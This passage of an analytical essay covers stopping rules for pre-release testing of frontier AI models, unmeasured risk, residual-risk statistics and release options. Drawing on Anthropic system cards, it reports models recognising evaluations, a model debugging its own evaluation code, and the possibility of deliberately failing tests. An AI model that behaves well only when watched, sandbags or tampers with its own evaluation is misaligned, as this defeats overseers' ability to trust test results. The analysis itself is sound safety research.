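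Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Amodei is describing how a delay affects Anthropic's competitive position. If the company had a three-month lead and its rivals kept working, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. That date moves much less, because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. The delay could therefore hurt the company's position considerably while giving society only a few extra days to prepare.

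Neither figure measures the cost or value of six more weeks of testing. The next model doesn't exist yet, so testers can't find dangers in it during the delay. Better alignment could still lower p for that model, and better security could lower L by making the model harder to steal. Anthropic's separate pause on general releases of new frontier models is more like the delays in the calculations above, because it holds back models until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

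## Risks that were not measured in time

Most of the calculations so far assume that the tests could find any danger if they ran long enough. In practice, testing usually ends with some dangers unmeasured. The developer then has to decide how the missing evidence should affect the release.

### Unfinished tests, missing tests and untrustworthy results

The easiest gap to deal with is a test that hasn't finished running, because more time would produce the answer. When deciding whether to finish it, the developer should ignore the days already spent. The earlier experiment, for example, needs 25 days and catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. If L is 1,000 and p is only 1 per cent, it averts an expected loss of 8, which doesn't justify a 25-day delay. But a developer that is already 20 days in should finish it, because only five more days are needed to avert the same expected loss.

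Sometimes no adequate test exists. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for any of the company's hacking evaluations to track further progress. The company also had a limited understanding of who was likely to attack with biological weapons and what abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find. Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour used about 100,000 queries, and the company accepted that it was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". By the rule of three, if 100,000 independent queries produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000, or about 3,000 failures in 100 million real queries. Anthropic's queries all grew out of about 750 starting instructions, so they were not independent, and the failure rate could be even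 higher.

A completed test can also give an unreliable result, for instance because the model recognised it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for three Claude models, and Anthropic published the results.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
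| When asked, recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested least often but was the best at recognising tests. (Guessing would give 50 per cent in the second row.) Testers who search transcripts for remarks about being tested could therefore conclude that the problem is shrinking when it is growing. The frequency of these remarks also does not follow a steady trend. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a later model, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 made more of them than Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although one of the company's audit tools suggested the opposite.

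Anthropic also tried suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being tested. It concluded that awareness of tests may modestly reduce bad behaviour, and that a much less aware model would behave only slightly worse than the test results showed. This is somewhat reassuring if the method suppressed the right patterns.

If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the effect on λ depends on whether it recognises tests at random. If it recognises a random 45.5 per cent of tests, λ falls from 0.10 to about 0.055, and the best deadline in the earlier example rises from 16.5 to 19 days. If it recognises every test of a certain kind, repeating that kind of test will never expose the danger, so λ for that danger is zero.

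Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company warned that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results. It didn't think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it expects teams to rely on such help more as models improve.

### How hidden danger changes the stopping date

In the earlier example, p was 5 per cent, λ was 0.10, L was 1,000 and c was 1, and the best deadline was 16.5 days. If the tests cannot reveal half of the dangers, then of 1,000 such models, 25 have a danger that the tests can find, 25 have a hidden one and 950 are acceptable.

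Only the visible dangers can raise an alarm. By the same reasoning that gave p*, testing should stop when the chance of a visible danger has fallen to 1 per cent. After t days without an alarm, that chance is

25e^(−0.1t) / (975 + 25e^(−0.1t))

The chance that a model without an alarm has a visible danger reaches 1 per cent after 9.3 days. By then, about 985 of the 1,000 models will have raised no alarm, including about 10 with a visible danger and all 25 with a hidden one. The chance that a model without an alarm is dangerous is therefore 3.5 per cent, of which 2.5 percentage points are unmeasured risk from hidden dangers.

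Tests that find less are worth running for less time, so the developer stops a week earlier than before and accepts more than three times as much remaining danger. The table shows how the best deadline changes with the hidden share of the danger.

| Share of the danger that is hidden | Best deadline (days) | Chance of danger at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0% |
| A quarter | 13.5 | 2.3% |
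| Half | 9.3 | 3.5% |
| Four fifths | 0 | 5.0% |

In the last row, the tests find so little that the developer shouldn't run them at all. A developer could follow the best stopping rule exactly and learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe, because reaching the stopping point shows only that more of the same testing isn't worth the delay.

A developer that doesn't know about the hidden half will test for the full 16.5 days and believe that p is 1 per cent when it is 3 per cent. The extra week of testing prevents about 5 units of loss but causes about 7, so unmeasured risk is not a reason to repeat the same tests.

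The hidden danger does count fully against release. If L is 1,000 and an acceptable model is worth 180 days of use, as in the earlier example, releasing after 9.3 days has an expected loss of 35 and an expected benefit of about 165, so release is still worthwhile. But if L is 10,000, the hidden danger alone adds an expected loss of at least 250, which is more than the model's whole value. No amount of the same testing can then justify release, although about 40 days would be enough if there were no hidden danger.

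### When to build a new test

The developer could build a test that reveals the hidden half. Suppose this takes five days, and the new test then runs for eight days with a λ of 0.2 for the hidden dangers. In eight days it catches

1 − e^(−0.2 × 8) = 80 per cent

of them. When L is 1,000 and the old tests have just ended, the new test averts an expected loss of about 20 for at most 13 days of delay. If it finds nothing, p falls from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

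As with the 25-day experiment, the developer must judge the project as a whole. It can also shorten the delay to eight days by building the new test while the old ones run, which is a good reason to look for gaps early in a campaign.

The project is worthwhile only if the new test works fairly well. If its λ is 0.1, it would avert about 14 units of loss in eight days, which would barely justify the delay. At 0.05 it would avert about 8 and not be worth building. Nobody knows λ for a test that doesn't exist yet, so a developer could try a rough version before committing to the project.

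In a small pilot with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had its automated auditor give the model control of a computer desktop with ordinary office software. The auditor got the model to help with kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, such as writing instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same pilot, so the weakness was not new. Longer text-only audits might never have found it.

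### Releasing without a clear result

Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and its preliminary work found no egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not trust this result and doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic published this as the reason for the missing assessment and released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

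*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, argues that Anthropic treated a serious warning as a minor procedural matter. The release was reasonable only if Anthropic's case for it held up without evidence from Apollo. Anthropic had its own audits, and the UK institute had found no attempts by the model to sabotage safety research. But the institute warned that the model's awareness of tests complicated these findings. Much of the other evidence therefore shared the weakness that had stopped Apollo. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi considered the release correct but described the process behind it as "breaking down".

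Developers have also responded to missing evidence by adding safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it could.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 and its research threshold, which at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had planned to use to rule this out. The company relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. As a precaution, it also met both requirements for a model over the threshold, through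 its existing security and the sabotage report mentioned earlier. But it published that report five days after the launch, too late for outsiders to influence the release.

The company was less cautious about its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that it had ruled this threshold out less clearly than it would like, but it did not apply the next level of protection. It had somewhat better evidence here, since experts who used the model in a trial still made critical errors that would have ruined their protocols. The work involved may also have influenced the decision, because adding new safeguards presumably takes more effort than writing a report.

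Precautions can be worthwhile before a risk is confirmed. OpenAI, for example, tightened security around Astra weeks before it could show that the model had reached the Critical level.

For some later models, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with older ones. In May 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it noted that it had already assessed Fable 5, a more capable model than Claude Opus 5, as posing very low alignment risk. A widely released model is a better basis for comparison than a restricted one, because months of public use may have revealed dangers that the tests missed.

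### Estimating what testers have not seen

A developer that wants to allow for unmeasured risk can get some idea of its size from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Testers count the kinds of failure they have seen exactly once and divide by the number of tests. The result estimates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test sessions with a model, the estimate is 1.2 per cent.

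Each of the 1,000 sessions can be set aside in turn and compared with the rest. If a session contains the only failure of its kind, that kind of failure does not appear in the other 999. This is true of 12 sessions, so about 1.2 per cent of new sessions should contain a kind of failure not seen in the first 1,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library, and 447 paths through the code had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 7 in a million, or about one new path every 96 seconds. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery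 would have been much less reliable, since they could change ten-thousandfold in seconds.

Böhme counted paths because the fuzzer found no crashes. An unseen crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. AI testers need a similar substitute. If they have seen no dangerous behaviour, the number of dangerous kinds seen once is zero, so the estimated chance of a new one is also zero, even after only five tests. They could count every kind of failure, including harmless ones, and use the estimated chance of a new kind as an upper limit on the chance of a new dangerous kind.

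The estimate can be badly wrong when tests are few. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed margin of error for N independent tests, which at 95 per cent confidence is

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80) / N)

The margin for 1,000 sessions is 16 percentage points, so the true value behind an estimate of 1.2 per cent could be as high as 17 per cent. The real error is usually smaller, because this margin has to hold in the worst case. Li and colleagues obtained tighter limits than two Good-Turing baselines by letting the limit adapt to the data. But the 10 per cent limit they certified was only a modest improvement on the true chance of a new kind of failure at the start, which was about 15 per cent.

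The method also assumes that each test is a fresh random draw. Modern fuzzers instead build on earlier inputs that produced interesting results, much as red-teamers do. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk when tests are chosen this way. Reaching the intended level of risk might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer than those estimates suggest.

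Estimates can also be too high, because one test may reveal many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme propose counting the runs that contain such elements instead of the elements themselves, which gives 0.03. On real programs, testers who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. A long session with an AI agent can also contain several new failures, so AI testers should count the sessions that contain them instead of the individual failures.

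*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea beyond situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too few times to be reliable. This suits AI testing, where one attempt at a task without a problem is little evidence that the model is reliable at it.

None of these methods can measure the hidden half of the danger in the example. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a Good-Turing estimate from text conversations would not have covered the spreadsheet. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

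### How far tests lag behind models

Tests also become outdated as models improve. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far AI can advance past a danger threshold before the tests reveal it. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with tests for each level. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r for each unit of the scale, the chance that a model at level y has passed the threshold y* unnoticed is

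e^(−r(y − y*))

In the paper's first example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. When the tests detect the crossing at all, the better set does so after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker set after 1.5. If each step is a new release, a developer using the weaker tests could release one or two models over the threshold before anyone knew.

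The results get much worse if evaluators lack good tests for the highest levels. When the detection rate above level 6 drops to 0.1, evaluators using the weaker set have a 40 per cent chance of never detecting the crossing, compared with just under 10 per cent before. If the threshold lies above the highest level with good tests, they miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time with either set. Tests for lower levels can't make up for this, however good they are. But spending the whole budget on tests for the highest levels leaves evaluators unable to detect a model approaching the threshold, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing it between lower and higher levels.

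The researchers chose these numbers for illustration. Their model puts all dangers on a single scale and assumes that tests never raise false alarms. They also found it hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations by Apollo and METR. Evaluators can therefore use this work to help decide which tests to build, but not to determine the size of the unmeasured risk for a particular AI model.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses real trends to simulate what happens when evaluators can't afford the hardest tasks. The simulation assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months and that a task twice as long costs twice as much to run. AI crosses the threshold when it can complete a task that takes a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If evaluators drop the hardest tasks and add up a weighted score for the rest, they notice the crossing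 late, and larger cuts make them more likely to miss it for the whole period up to 2030.

Evaluators avoided this lag by fitting a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The curve lets them estimate performance on long tasks from results on shorter ones, so they can detect the crossing even after large budget cuts. This improvement takes little extra work, which suits a developer short of time. But in the simulation, every future model's curve is equally steep. The method could fail if a model suddenly became good at long tasks or deliberately failed the short ones.

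### Deciding with part of the risk unmeasured

The choice is hardest when L is 10,000 and half the danger is hidden. In that case, the old tests are worth running for about 32 days. After that, p is 2.7 per cent and an acceptable model has about 148 days of use left. The table compares four responses, using illustrative figures for the effects of restriction and monitoring.

| Response | Assumed effect | Expected benefit | Expected loss |
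|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst and withhold | No use and no harm | 0 | 0 |
| Use a stated prior and release fully if benefit exceeds loss | Full use and full harm | 144 | 266 |
| Release with restrictions | Half the benefit, a tenth of the harm | 72 | 27 |
| Release and monitor | Full benefit, half the harm | 144 | 133 |

With these numbers, the stated prior rules out a full release, and a restricted release is the best of the four options. Building the new test first and running it for 20 days would be better still, with a net value of about 105. The developer could also offer restricted access while it builds and runs the test.

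thezvi makes a case for assuming the worst. If a model does well on every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or find better tests. The trouble is that something always remains unmeasured, so a developer that applied this to every conceivable danger would never release anything. The presumption is more workable if it covers only named capabilities that the existing tests can no longer rule out. It then gives the developer a reason to build a better test, because a convincing result would lift the presumption. Assuming the worst also need not mean withholding the model if suitable safeguards exist.

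Stating a prior for hidden danger avoids a general ban, but it is open to the earlier objection that a developer can pick numbers to suit its launch date. Leaving hidden danger out of the calculation is no more neutral, because that sets its chance at zero. The developer also doesn't need a precise figure. In this example, full release is worthwhile only if p is below about 1.5 per cent, so the developer only has to judge whether the hidden part is above or below about 1.4 per cent. Past campaigns offer some guidance. If later tests or users had exposed a serious danger in one of 20 models that passed, the developer would need a good reason for an estimate far below 5 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because some of those models may have dangers that nobody has found yet.

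Restrictions on access work best against dangers that depend on who uses the model. They help less when a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, because it may do so with trusted partners too. Limiting the number of users and the systems the model can reach still reduces the damage, and partners can agree to closer logging than the public would accept. The game-theoretic argument for giving defenders early access is about known hacking skills, so it is little help with dangers nobody has identified.

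Releasing a model and monitoring it has the opposite weakness, because people may already have suffered harm by the time the developer finds the problem. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* warns that risk can keep rising until a disaster happens, and that the lack of one so far is only modest evidence of safety. Monitoring is therefore a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes, and it doesn't work at all for published weights. For frequent, reversible failures, however, monitoring has an advantage over any test, because a model that recognises tests can't dismiss real work as a test. Anthropic used internal and external pilots of Opus 4.6 partly to see how the model behaved outside its evaluations. A developer can get much of this benefit before a full release by running such a pilot and deciding beforehand which findings would end it.
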